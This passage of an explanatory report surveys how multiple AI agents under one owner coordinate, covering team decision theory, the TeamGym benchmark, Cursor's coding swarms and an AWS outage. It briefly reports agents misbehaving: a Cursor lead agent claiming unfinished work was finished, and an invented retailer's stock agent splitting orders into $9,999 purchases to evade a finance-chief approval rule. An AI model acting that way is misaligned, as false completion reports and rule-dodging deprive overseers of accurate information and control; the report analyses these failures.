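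In *Team Decision Problems* (1962), Radner found conditions under which this can't happen. Apart from technical requirements that keep the averages finite, there are three:

- No member's action affects what another member observes.
- The payoff changes smoothly with the actions, without kinks.
- The payoff is concave in all the actions taken together, so a compromise halfway between two joint plans is never worse than the average of the two.

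If these conditions hold, any person-by-person optimal set of rules is also the best for the team. The claim that has to wait for the slower agent fails the smoothness condition, because its cost has a kink where the two times are equal. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* recounts that Radner also showed that linear rules are optimal when costs are quadratic and all the uncertain quantities follow bell curves.

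The booking example satisfies Radner's conditions as long as *q* is between −1 and 1. At *q* = 1.2, the payoff is no longer concave in the two actions together. Adjusting by the local need is still person-by-person optimal, with an expected payoff of 2. But if the northern agent always adds another 10 bookings and the southern agent always cuts another 10, the expected payoff rises to 42. Either change alone would reduce it from 2 to −98. An owner of both agents can make both changes at once, but won't find them by testing one prompt at a time.

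### Actions that also serve as signals

Most pipelines don't meet Radner's condition about observations, because one agent's output is another's input. The control theorist Hans Witsenhausen showed how much that condition matters in *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control* (1968).

His problem has two agents. The first sees a number *x*₀, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and can shift it by an amount *u*₁. The second sees the shifted number *x*₁ = *x*₀ + *u*₁ with random noise added, and makes a guess *u*₂. The agents share the cost

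*k*²·*u*₁² + (*x*₁ − *u*₂)²,

so they pay for the shift and for the error in the guess. With quadratic costs and bell curves, one might expect linear rules to be best, but Witsenhausen proved that they aren't.

Suppose the original number has a standard deviation of 5, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and *k*² is 0.04. The best linear rules then have an average cost of 0.96. If the first agent instead moves every positive number to 5 and every negative number to −5, its action encodes the number's sign in a form the second agent can usually read despite the noise. The second agent can guess 5 or −5 according to the sign of its reading, and it will almost always be exactly right. The average cost falls to 0.40, nearly all of it from the first agent's shifts.

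An owner that started from the best linear rules and improved one agent at a time would never find this code. If one agent follows a linear rule, the other's best response is also linear, so changing only one agent's rule can't improve on the best linear pair. An owner that had already thought of the code could write it into both prompts.

Codes can also arise by accident. Suppose a fraud agent sends each claim to one of two queues, and the payout agent sees only which queue a claim came from. The queues organise the work, but they also give the payout agent information about each claim. If an engineer later reassigns claims between the queues to balance the workload, the payout agent loses that information, even though neither agent's prompt has changed. Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, note that ordinary actions can carry information this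 way even in teams without explicit messages.

### How hard it is to find the best rules

Instead of designing the rules by hand, the owner might have a computer search for them. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) studies how long such a search can take. In its model, every agent makes its own observation and chooses an action at each step, and the combined actions affect both the shared reward and what happens next. A shorter version from 2000, by Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, describes the task as "centralized planning for distributed agents", which also fits an owner writing every prompt.

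A rule now has to cover every sequence of observations an agent might make. Suppose there are five steps, and at each one an agent makes one of two possible observations and then takes one of two actions. The agent could have any of 62 observation histories, so it has 2⁶² possible rules. Two such agents have 2¹²⁴ possible pairs of rules, or about 2 × 10³⁷.

A single agent with incomplete information can work backwards from the last step and plan for each of its many possible histories separately. Two agents can't do this, because one agent's best action after a given history depends on what the other agent would do after every history that agent might have had in the meantime.

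Bernstein and colleagues proved that finding the best rules is NEXP-complete, even for two agents. This means it is as hard as any problem in NEXP, a class of problems for which just checking a proposed solution can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. No algorithm can find the best rules in every case in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. This limit is proven and holds whether or not P equals NP.

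The proof turns a known puzzle into a team problem. The puzzle is to cover a huge square grid with tiles when only certain kinds of tile may lie next to each other. Each of two agents sees the position of one random square and names a tile for it. They lose a point if they name different tiles for the same square, or incompatible tiles for neighbouring squares. Neither knows which square the other has seen, so they can be sure of avoiding penalties only if both follow the same valid tiling of the whole grid. The planner therefore has to find one such tiling in advance and give it to both agents.

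Communication can make the planning much easier. Pynadath and Tambe worked out the difficulty for several combinations of what agents see and what they can tell one another:

| What the agents see and share | Difficulty of finding the best rules |
|---|---|
| Separate observations, with no messages or costly ones | NEXP-complete |
| Separate observations, with free messages | PSPACE-complete, the same as for one agent with incomplete information |
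| Observations that together reveal the whole situation, with free messages | P-complete, the same as for one agent that sees everything |

PSPACE problems can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, though they may take a very long time, and P problems can be solved in polynomial time. Pynadath and Tambe also proved that when communication carries no penalty, no team can do better than one whose members report everything they see, because an agent with all the information can always act as it would have with less.

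"Free" is a strong assumption here because it means that sending messages carries no penalty, and that messages arrive at once and without errors and stay in every agent's memory. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein found that adding communication did not change the worst-case difficulty of the classes of problem they analysed. However, they identified some classes of team problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

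These are worst-case results, so a particular claims pipeline may still be easy to plan, especially if its steps hardly affect one another. But even an owner that can write every rule has no general method for finding the best ones. It will usually test a limited number of designs and keep one that works well enough.

### Facts that never come up

Psychologists have found that people often do badly at sharing what they know, so an owner may not get full reporting just by telling its agents to share. In a hidden-profile experiment, the facts that everyone has favour one option, while the facts that only one member has would, if combined, favour another. For example, three reviewers might all know that a repair firm is cheap and quick, while one also knows that it lost its licence, another that its last roof leaked, and the third that it is being sued. Garold Stasser and William Titus reported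 in 1985 that groups tend to favour facts that members already share over those that only one of them knows when they discuss a decision.

In 2026, Li, Naito and Shirado tested 15 language models on 65 problems of this kind and reported systematic failures when the facts were spread across agents. This suggests that a common goal and an open communication channel are not enough, but it does not show how much a team loses at each stage of finding, reporting and combining the facts.

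### How TeamGym measures the loss

In *TeamGym* (October 2026), Park, Jeong and colleagues tried to separate some of these stages. They built problems from 12 collections of real material, including contracts, tax cases, company filings, medical records and software code. Every problem has a reference answer and a set of pivotal facts that are just enough to reach it.

A set of facts is sufficient if at least one decision would be best in every case that fits those facts. A sufficient set is pivotal if removing any one fact would make it insufficient. To find a pivotal set, the researchers collected the passages that supported the reference answer. They then used source annotations, recorded reasoning and language models to check that the whole set supported the answer, and that removing any passage left the answer unsupported or in doubt. For software repairs, which can have several correct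 solutions, they used a looser test based on whether the evidence helped a model produce a working repair.

One problem is to calculate how many digital customers the US health company CVS had per billion dollars of revenue in each of three divisions, and to identify the division with the most. The four facts needed are the company-wide total of 47 million digital customers and the divisions' revenues of 91.4, 169.2 and 106.6 billion dollars. The answers are 0.51, 0.28 and 0.44 million customers per billion, so the first division, health care benefits, has the highest ratio. If four agents each hold one of these facts, none of them can calculate any of the ratios alone.

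The checks on the pivotal facts were fairly reassuring. GPT-5.5 solved every problem in the evaluation at least once when given all of these facts. GPT-5.4, which the researchers had not used to build the problems, reviewed 40 of them and agreed that a fact was necessary in 129 of 134 cases. It also found two problems in which one participant had enough information to answer alone. Eight human raters, two for each subject area, reviewed 20 of the finished sets of facts, mixed with 20 others that a model had judged insufficient or padded with unnecessary facts. Both raters judged every finished set sufficient, and in 18 of the 20 both considered every fact necessary.

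Park and colleagues compared three conditions:

1. One model receives all the pivotal facts and makes the decision.
2. Each participant in a team receives one pivotal fact. A coordinator, running on the same model, questions one participant at a time and makes the decision after 15 replies.
3. The same team works on the same problem, but each participant receives documents that contain its fact and has to find it.

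The experiment covered eight models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, three sizes of Gemma 3 and two of Qwen3. Averaged over the 12 collections, the success rate fell from about 63% to 41% when the facts were spread across a team, and to 21% when the agents also had to find the facts in documents. The paper calls the first drop, of 22.9 percentage points, the communication gap and the second, of 19.9 points, the retrieval gap.

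The CVS problem shows how a team can fail at each stage. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it when working alone with all four facts. In the team condition, the coordinator asked 15 questions and received only empty replies, so it refused to calculate anything. In the document condition, one participant attributed the 169.2 billion dollars to the wrong division, others reported that their excerpts were insufficient, and the coordinator gave up. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved the problem in all three conditions.

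### What the two gaps combine

The losses differed greatly between models, which the averages don't show. GPT-5.5, the strongest of the eight on most collections, lost less than 7 points on seven of the 12 when the facts were divided. Its losses were much larger on software, where its success rate fell from 84.4% to 43.8% at answering questions about code and from 72.2% to 19.4% at repairing it. Better models may therefore remove much of the communication gap on some kinds of work sooner than on others.

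Some of the gap also has little to do with sharing knowledge. In the legal problems, 276 team runs ended because the software could not parse a participant's reply, and 250 of those involved the two Claude models. Excluding all runs without a valid final answer shrinks the communication gap on legal problems from 25.5 to 20.5 points. The team condition also changes the decision-maker's job, because a model that previously had the facts now has to ask for them. The 22.9-point gap combines all these effects.

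The retrieval gap isn't purely a cost of teamwork either, since a single agent can also miss facts in long documents. Park and colleagues tested this by giving one model all the participants' documents. The table shows GPT-5.5's success rates on six of the collections:

| Material | One agent, pivotal facts | Team, pivotal facts | Team, documents | One agent, all documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
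| Company filings (FinDVer) | 86.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% | 36.7% |
| Financial reports (FinLongDocQA) | 100% | 93.3% | 90.0% | 73.3% |
| Medical records (MLCR) | 96.6% | 65.5% | 37.9% | 31.0% |
| Biomedical papers (EvidenceBench) | 93.3% | 88.9% | 20.0% | 31.1% |
| Tax cases (SARA) | 93.3% | 91.1% | 22.2% | 40.0% |
| Banking rules (eCFR Casebook) | 100% | 83.3% | 55.6% | 88.9% |

Each collection had only 18 to 45 problems, so small differences mean little, but the team did much better than the lone reader on company filings and much worse on banking rules. An owner deciding whether to split up a task should therefore compare the team with one agent reading all the documents, because nobody will have picked out the key facts beforehand.

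The document condition also departs from team theory, which assumes that members can act on whatever they observe. A language model may fail to notice that a sentence in its context matters, so an owner who gives the right file to the right agent cannot assume that the agent knows what is in it.

### Narrow questions and unhelpful answers

In some of the tests, the coordinator's questions kept participants from sharing some facts. Park and colleagues examined 59 finance problems using the two Qwen3 models and found that teams did better when participants took turns than when a coordinator questioned them. The advantage was 17.8 points when each participant's documents contained one pivotal fact, and 31.4 points when one participant's documents contained all but one of the facts. The coordinator tended to ask that participant about one topic and got an answer on only that topic.

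The researchers then replayed the coordinated conversations with the same speakers in the same order, but replaced each question with "It is your turn to contribute." The extra disadvantage from concentrating the facts was no longer statistically detectable. A coordinator can't ask specifically for a fact it doesn't know exists, so an owner may get better results by having the coordinator invite each agent to report anything relevant.

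More reporting can also do harm. In Pynadath and Tambe's theorem, extra information never hurts because an ideal agent can ignore it. Park and colleagues tested real models on 44 tax problems in which some participants held no pivotal facts. When those participants received documents anyway, their messages grew from about 371 to 1,396 tokens (words or pieces of words) per run, and the team's success rate fell from about 70% to 21%. Deleting their messages before the final decision raised the rate back to 69%. The experiment doesn't show whether the length of the messages or their content caused the drop. The participants shared a payoff, and nothing in the tests gave them a reason to mislead or to withhold facts on purpose.

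Very short messages also lowered success rates. When Park and colleagues raised the limit on each message from 32 to 128 tokens, GPT-5.5's success rate on 53 contract and court-case problems rose from 55.3% to 78.6%. Raising the limit to 256 tokens brought no further improvement. An owner can easily adjust such limits, but the best setting will depend on the task.

### Training on the team's result

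An owner that trains its own models can also reward the whole team for its final answer and let the agents learn what to say. Park and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. They used reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely if it leads to a higher reward. The reward was GPT-5.5's grade for the team's final decision, with nothing extra for speaking or asking good questions.

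In one experiment, researchers trained the coordinator and the participants together on commercial contracts. The team's average grade rose from 12.0% to 22.4% on the contract problems that the researchers also used to select the best version of the model. The coordinator questioned every participant in 80.6% of these problems before training and in all of them afterwards. This behaviour carried over to 26 problems about merger agreements, but the average grade on them rose only from 5.1% to 5.6%.

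A second experiment used financial problems and had no coordinator. Each participant either chose the next speaker or ended the conversation and made the decision itself. On 40 new problems with four participants, the average grade rose from 25.5% to 40.8%, and the share of runs in which everyone spoke rose from 62.5% to 82.5%.

On these financial problems, training mainly improved the conversation. The researchers tested this on 40 validation problems by combining conversations from before and after training with decision-makers from before and after. The newer conversations raised the grade by about 7 points with either decision-maker, while the newer decision-maker made no measurable difference.

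The improvement did not always come from sharing more facts. In one validation set, the share of pivotal facts that appeared in the conversation rose from 38.0% to 53.9% after training. In the new four-participant problems, it stayed at 63.1%, although more of the agents spoke and the teams reached a final decision more often.

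## Agreeing on one plan and deciding who directs it

Agents that share a goal and all the relevant facts can still fail by following different plans. Several plans may each work well if every agent follows the same one, but an agent can't work out which plan the others will choose just from wanting the best result. A sole owner can name the plan in advance, put one agent in charge of choosing it, or avoid the problem by giving the whole job to a single agent.

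### Two stable plans, one of them worse

Suppose an insurer's intake and payout agents can record losses in a new format, A, or an old one, B. The new format holds more detail, but either works only if both agents use it. Both agents receive the score in the table:

| | Payout agent uses A | Payout agent uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Intake agent uses A | 2 | 0 |
| Intake agent uses B | 0 | 1 |

Both agents would prefer that they both use A. But if both use B, an agent that switches alone lowers the score from 1 to 0. Game theorists call such a person-by-person optimum a Nash equilibrium. Both using A is also a Nash equilibrium, and the question of which equilibrium the agents reach is called equilibrium selection.

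The common payoff ranks the two plans, but each agent still has to guess what the other will do. If the chance that the other uses A is *p*, then using A gives an average payoff of 2*p* and using B gives 1 − *p*. A is therefore the better choice only if *p* is above one-third. An agent whose files are all in the old format could reasonably estimate that *p* is lower and stay with B.

The owner can settle the matter by writing "use A" into both prompts, as long as it changes both at the same time. But it has to know there is a choice to make, and it can't settle in advance the questions that arise only once the agents are working.

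### Identical agents that have to do different things

Other jobs require the agents to act differently, and identical configuration makes that harder. Dana Angluin showed in *Local and Global Properties in Networks of Processors* (1980) that identical processors in a symmetric network may be unable to elect a leader. Suppose four copies of a program are arranged in a ring, and each exchanges messages with its two neighbours. The program is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same behaviour. If all four copies start in the same state, they send and receive the same messages and move to the same next state. If one ever declares itself leader, the other three do so at the same moment. The same problem arises with any deterministic program that all four copies run, however clever it is.

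Random choices can break the symmetry, but they waste effort. If ten agents each pick one of ten tasks at random, the chance that nobody picks a given task is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. On average, about 3.5 tasks go untouched while several agents duplicate work on the rest.

Fixing one agent's choice doesn't improve this average. If the owner tells one agent to take the first task, that task is covered, but only nine agents remain to cover the other nine tasks. Each of those tasks goes untouched with probability 0.9⁹, so the average is 9 × 0.9⁹, which equals 10 × 0.9¹⁰. The average begins to fall only when the owner gives a second agent a different fixed task. If the owner numbers all ten agents and matches them to the tasks, no task goes untouched.

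Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) proved in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* that this is a general pattern. They studied teams whose interchangeable members have a common payoff and all follow the same rule. If no small change to the shared rule would raise the payoff, then no change to a single member's rule, however large, would raise it either.

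The proof is by contradiction. If one agent could raise the payoff by switching to some other action, every agent could instead switch to that action with a tiny probability *ε*. The chance that exactly one agent switches is proportional to *ε*, while the chance that two or more do is proportional to *ε*². Because *ε*² is far smaller, the benefit from lone switches outweighs any harm from simultaneous ones. A small change to the shared rule would therefore raise the payoff, which contradicts the assumption that no small change could.

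In one example, two self-driving taxis serve two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis take different groups and 1 if both go for the same group. If both taxis must follow the same rule, the best one is to toss a coin, which gives 1.5 on average. If one taxi switches to always taking the workers while the other keeps tossing a coin, the average is still 1.5, but the other taxi can then raise the payoff to 2 by always taking the group going home. A developer that trains one set of parameters for every copy, and then retrains a single copy, could miss this improvement because changing one taxi alone brings no gain.

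Emmons and colleagues also generated random games with two to five players and two to five actions, and searched for the best shared rule in each. The best rule they found involved chance in 36% to 60% of games, depending on the size of the game. In those games, several agents could do better by changing their rules in different ways at once. This never happened in a second set of games, where the highest payoffs always came from everyone acting alike.

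Copies of a language model can make very similar choices, even though they usually pick their words partly at random. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that started work on a game at the same time. Eighteen of them created a branch, or separate line of work on the code, with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, Anthropic asked a group of agents to work together and each create something impressive. More than half chose one of two projects, a program that traces rays of light or a compiler that can compile itself, although they could have talked to one another first. Ten agents with preferences this similar would probably leave more tasks untouched than ten agents choosing tasks at random.

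### Conventions that only some partners know

Agents that learn together often settle arbitrary choices by convention. Hengyuan Hu and colleagues illustrated the problem with a game in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020). Two players each choose one of ten levers without talking, and they get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

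A pair that trains together will tend to settle on one of the nine levers and score 1 every time. But if agents from different pairs play together, each will pull the lever its own pair settled on, and they will match only about one time in nine. Agents that haven't trained together do better to pull the lever that pays 0.9, because it is the only one that stands out. Hu and colleagues designed a training method that favours plans like this, which still work if a partner has labelled the interchangeable options differently. They tested it on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Agents trained in the usual way played well with their training partners but badly with agents from separate training runs. The new method improved play between agents from separate runs.

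When an owner replaces the model behind one agent, the new agent may not share the conventions the other agents have learned. Suppose an intake agent has learned to leave a field blank when a customer reports no damage, and a new payout agent treats blank fields as missing data. Claims will stall, even though neither convention is wrong. Because the owner alone controls both agents, it can easily fix the mismatch once someone notices it, either by writing the convention into both prompts or by training the two agents together.

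### A race between Amazon's own processes

In October 2025, a fault at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, showed how much damage automated processes can do when they share one owner and one purpose. The processes were ordinary software, not language models, and kept DynamoDB, an Amazon database service, reachable. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains what happened to the service's entries in DNS, the system that turns internet names into numerical addresses.

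One process, the Planner, regularly wrote a plan for which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another process, the Enactor, put these plans into effect. The copies worked independently in separate locations so that the service could survive the loss of one. Late on 19 October, two of them interfered with each other:

1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, started applying it, and met unusually long delays.
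2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and the second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The first Enactor then reached the service's main regional address and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, so nothing stopped it.
4. The second Enactor ran its usual clean-up and deleted very old plans, including the one that the first had just put into force.

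This removed every numerical address for the region and prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. DynamoDB was disrupted for nearly three hours, and services that depended on it had problems until the following afternoon.

Both Enactors were performing their assigned tasks, and their goals never conflicted. Applying a newer plan and deleting an obsolete one are both sensible, but each action relied on an assumption that the other Enactor had made false. AWS had added the extra Enactors for safety, yet the accident could not have happened with only one. Rechecking the plan's age at the moment of writing would have guarded against the overwrite. AWS switched off this automation worldwide until it could fix the race condition and add protection against incorrect plans.

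A second failure followed the repair. The software that manages Amazon's physical servers had lost its leases, the time-limited registrations that make a server available for new work. It tried to renew them across the whole region, but there were so many that leases expired before it could finish, and the retries lengthened the queue. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart machines.

Anthropic's agents produced a similar jam when they managed job queues on a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Requesting more often helps an agent get a slot, but not when every agent does it.

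### Who should decide

The usual remedy is to let one agent decide for the rest. Ricardo Alonso, Wouter Dessein and Niko Matouschek examined the equivalent choice inside firms in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (2008). In their model, each of two divisions has to adapt to local conditions and coordinate with the other.

For example, suppose two regional agents set the deadline by which customers must send in documents. Ten days is ideal for the north and 20 for the south, but different deadlines confuse the shared office staff. A plan's penalty is the sum of each deadline's squared distance from its local ideal, plus twice the squared difference between the two deadlines. If each region uses its own ideal, the penalty is 200. A common deadline of 15 days has a penalty of 50, and the best plan, 14 days in the north and 16 in the south, has a penalty of 40.

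Anyone who knows both ideals can work out this plan, so if the agents share the score and can exchange their two numbers, either a central agent or the regional agents can make the decision equally well. The choice of who decides matters in the economists' model because each manager cares more about its own division and can distort what it reports. As coordination becomes more important, headquarters compromises more between the divisions, so each manager has more reason to exaggerate its local needs. Communication between the managers, however, improves because each has more to gain from fitting in with the other. Leaving decisions to the divisions can therefore be better even when coordination is extremely important, provided the managers aren't too biased towards their own divisions.

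An owner whose agents act on a common payoff doesn't have to worry about exaggeration. Central direction still takes time and attention, which the model doesn't include. An orchestrator has to read what the other agents send, its context can fill up, and the others may have to wait for its answer.

### The case for a single agent

The strongest objection to these coordination mechanisms is that a sole owner could merge the agents into one. A firm needs many employees because no one person can do all the work, but a language model can switch from reading policies to calculating payments within one context. A single agent does not have to guess a partner's plan or risk losing information in handoffs. The objection is weaker when work has to happen in parallel or does not fit in one context.

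In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested this across six kinds of task with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They compared one agent with four kinds of team, using the same prompts, tools and total computing budget. In an independent team, agents worked apart and a final step joined their results without checking them. A centralised team had an orchestrator, a decentralised team debated as equals, and a hybrid team had an orchestrator but also let the other agents message each other directly.

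The table compares the average success of one agent with that of a team under an orchestrator. The last column gives the relative change.

| Task | One agent | Team with orchestrator | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% | −1.2% |
| Software repair | 52% | 51% | −3.1% |
| Command-line work | 34% | 28% | −19.2% |
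| Crafting in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | −50.3% |

The financial questions were easy to divide, since one agent could read the news while another searched company filings and a third looked at operations. In the Minecraft task, a single agent could make a stone wall in three steps: look up the recipe, place the material and craft the wall. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe, although looking it up was instant, and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. Only the third agent did anything useful. Independent teams did even worse on this task, succeeding 17% of the time.

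Averaged over all tasks and team types, teams did 0.3% worse than one agent, but results ranged from 70% worse to 80.8% better. No type of team was best on every task. Teams that debated as equals scored slightly higher than one agent on office tasks (66%) and web research (35%). The software and command-line tests used only 20 problems each, so small differences on them mean little.

Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents tend to reduce performance once a lone agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, because there is less to gain and coordination still uses part of the budget. This is plausible, and it matched 94% of the combinations of model and task in the software and command-line tests. But the debating teams' gain on office tasks is an exception, and the effect was no longer statistically significant at the 5% level after correction for multiple tests. If the pattern holds,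 better models will strengthen the case for a single agent on any given task, though owners may start giving teams larger tasks.

The structure of the team also affected how mistakes spread. By the study's measure, errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams and 4.4-fold under an orchestrator that could check the work. These figures estimate, from the records of the runs, how much extra work coordination failures caused. The difference in failure rates was much smaller, with independent teams failing 63% of tasks and lone agents 53%. Adding channels of communication didn't prevent coordination failures, such as misread messages and clashes over who does what. These occurred at a rate of 12.4% in hybrid teams, compared with 1.8% in teams with only an orchestrator.

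With Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven agents and fell in larger teams. In web development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, but total token use kept rising as teams grew.

### When a team also gets a bigger budget

Comparisons that favour teams often give them more resources. *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published by Anthropic in June 2025, describes a product in which a lead agent sends others to search for information in parallel. According to the software company ZenML, a team led by Claude Opus 4, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the other agents, did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone in Anthropic's internal tests. But token use explained 80% of the variation in performance, and the system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Much of the gain may therefore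 have come from more searching and reading, which a single agent can also do, though more slowly.

In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) tried to separate the effect of organisation from that of access to information. They arranged agents built on one model in five ways and asked them to forecast the outcomes of 100 prediction markets. All five arrangements had the same tools and prompt template, and none could search the web. After correction for multiple comparisons, no difference in accuracy between any two arrangements was statistically significant. A hundred questions may be too few to detect modest differences, so the result doesn't prove that organisation is irrelevant.

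Anthropic's 2026 study compares agents that coordinate with agents that only run in parallel. In the coordinated setup, 45 agents shared a forum and were asked to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects and review one another's findings. Each agent had its own virtual machine, but all had the same prompt. With Claude Mythos Preview, this swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million.

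The swarm found about three times as many flaws per token as the independent agents, but it could search anywhere, while they were told to search only assigned parts of each project's core code. About half of the swarm's discoveries were outside the core code. Within it, Anthropic judged the two methods to be comparable per token. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets of results, so using both methods would have found many more than either alone. The swarm's agents built their own tools and specialised in certain kinds of flaw, which suggests that the forum helped them divide the work. A swarm of Claude Opus 4.8 agents found only 41 flaws, so the swarm's advantage depended heavily on the model.

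### Hierarchy in fleets of coding agents

In a bug hunt, one agent can fail without spoiling another's work, but building a large program is harder to divide because the parts have to fit together. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, had experimented with organising hundreds of agents into something like a software team. Their main project was to build a web browser from scratch.

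Lin explains in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that Cursor first gave all the agents equal status. They claimed tasks in a shared file, which an agent had to lock before editing so that two agents couldn't claim the same task. Agents held the locks too long or forgot to release them, and 20 agents slowed to the output of two or three. Cursor then let agents write without a lock but rejected a write if the file had changed since the agent last read it. That was more reliable, but the agents avoided difficult tasks in favour of small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the whole project.

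Cursor next tried several hierarchies, which Lin describes in more detail in *Towards self-driving codebases*. In one, a single lead agent planned the project, assigned tasks, reviewed code and merged the results. It became overloaded, and sometimes stopped for no clear reason or reported that the job was finished when it wasn't. In the design that worked, a main planner could pass parts of the project to subplanners. Each worker carried out a single task without communicating with other workers, then reported to the planner that had requested it.

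Cursor removed an "integrator" agent that handled quality control for every change because it had become a bottleneck for hundreds of worker agents. Requiring perfect code before every change also slowed the work, because many agents would rush to fix the same small error and get in one another's way. Cursor therefore accepted a low, steady rate of errors. The agents wrote more than a million lines of code in about a week, although the browser they built was far from a polished product.

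Later in 2026, Cursor compared this system with a redesigned one. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* reports that both had to recreate SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual, without the original code or internet access. Cursor ran each system with four combinations of models and measured the share of queries in a hidden test suite that each version answered correctly. After four hours, the new system scored between 73% and 85%, compared with 11% to 77% for the old one. All four new versions eventually reached 100%.

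The old system's worst problem was that planners unknowingly made the same design decision in different ways. With the model Grok 4.5, it split the program into 54 packages, including three for the database language SQL, while the new system used nine in total. The old run also had more than 70,000 merge conflicts (clashes between changes to the same code) before Cursor stopped it after about two hours. The new run had fewer than 1,000 in four hours.

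In the new system, planners had to make design decisions themselves and ensure that no two branches of the project decided the same question. Agents recorded these decisions in shared documents, and code that relied on a decision referred to the relevant document. A neutral agent resolved merge conflicts, because workers tended to overwrite the other change or abandon their own. Cursor had earlier removed the integrator partly because it thought workers could handle conflicts themselves. The new agent had a narrower role than the integrator and stepped in only when two changes conflicted.

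Announcing a hierarchy in the prompt may achieve much less than Cursor's hierarchy did. Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a browser-based fantasy game. One prompt told the agents to form teams, another specified the kinds of team, and a third made one agent the chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. The choice of prompt made little difference, and all the games were bad. Cursor's hierarchy went beyond job titles by changing what each agent worked on, whom it reported to and how its changes entered the code.

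The choice of model made more difference than the prompt in Anthropic's experiment. With 80 agents, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes to the shared code, but few were accepted into the main version. Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent stayed in its own files. Only Claude Sonnet 5 had a high acceptance rate while doing substantial work on shared files. Agents may therefore have fewer conflicts because they avoid one another, not because they have learned to work together.

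Where to put the best model depends on the task. In Cursor's SQLite test, a strong planner with cheap workers produced results of similar quality to a team that used GPT-5.5 throughout, for $1,339 instead of $10,565. In web research, Kim and colleagues found that teams did better with strong workers and a weaker orchestrator than with the opposite arrangement. This is probably because a detailed plan settles most of the difficult questions in a programming project, while a web research agent has to judge each page as it finds it.

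Neither Anthropic's game experiment nor Cursor's test shows whether one agent would have done as well. Cursor ran Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 as single agents on the SQLite task and published the code Opus wrote. But it graded those runs only informally and drew no conclusions about their quality.

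## Giving each agent its own target

An owner that could give all its agents the same target often gives each one a separate target. One reason is that companies rarely design all their agents at once. Reid and colleagues expect business units to automate their work separately and connect the agents later. A personnel agent registering a new employee would then have to deal with an IT agent that grants access and a finance agent that sets up pay. Managers already judge each unit by some figure, such as cost, speed or sales, so it is easiest to give the unit's agent that figure as its target. Separate figures also make faults easier to find. If profit falls, any of twenty agents could be responsible, whereas a fall in one agent's delivery rate points to that agent.

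But agents with different targets no longer have a common payoff, so the conflicts that sole ownership could have removed can return.

### Two agents and one purchasing budget

Reid and colleagues illustrate mixed motive dynamics, the last of their six failure modes, with an invented retailer. Its agents depend on one another but also compete over money. The stock agent tries to keep every product in stock, while the cash agent tries to minimise the money tied up in unsold goods.

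1. The stock agent notices that a product sometimes sells out, and starts ordering enough to keep three months' supply in reserve.
2. The cash agent sees money sitting in slow-moving goods and delays the orders.
3. The stock agent marks every order "critical".
4. The cash agent requires the finance chief's approval for orders above $10,000.
5. The stock agent splits its large orders into purchases of $9,999.

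The retailer loses its bulk discounts and swings between shortages and surpluses, while both agents meet their targets. Neither has misunderstood its instructions, and a more capable stock agent would probably have found the $9,999 trick sooner. The owner could stop the agents from working against each other by scoring both on profit, but it would first have to estimate how many customers it loses when it misses a sale, which separate targets let it avoid.

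Reid and colleagues suggest simulating several months of purchasing and recording total profit alongside each agent's figure, since the agents' own figures won't reveal the problem. A language model can also classify each change to an order as cooperative, hostile or an attempt to get round a rule. If split orders become more common while both agents' figures hold steady, the agents are probably working against each other.

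Reid and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on real failures of this kind, partly because companies have reason not to disclose them. Most of what is known about separate targets comes from the economics of firms run by people, and each result depends on assumptions that may not hold for software.

### Sharing the credit for joint work

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied workers who produce something together when nobody can observe each one's contribution. Suppose four agents produce an output equal to the sum of their efforts, and an effort of *e* costs the agent *e*²/2. The surplus is largest when each agent's effort is 1, because beyond that extra effort costs more than it produces. Output is then 4 and the total cost is 2, which leaves a surplus of 2. But if the agents split the output equally, each receives only a quarter of what it adds, so it stops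 at an effort of 0.25. Output falls to 1 and the surplus to 0.875.

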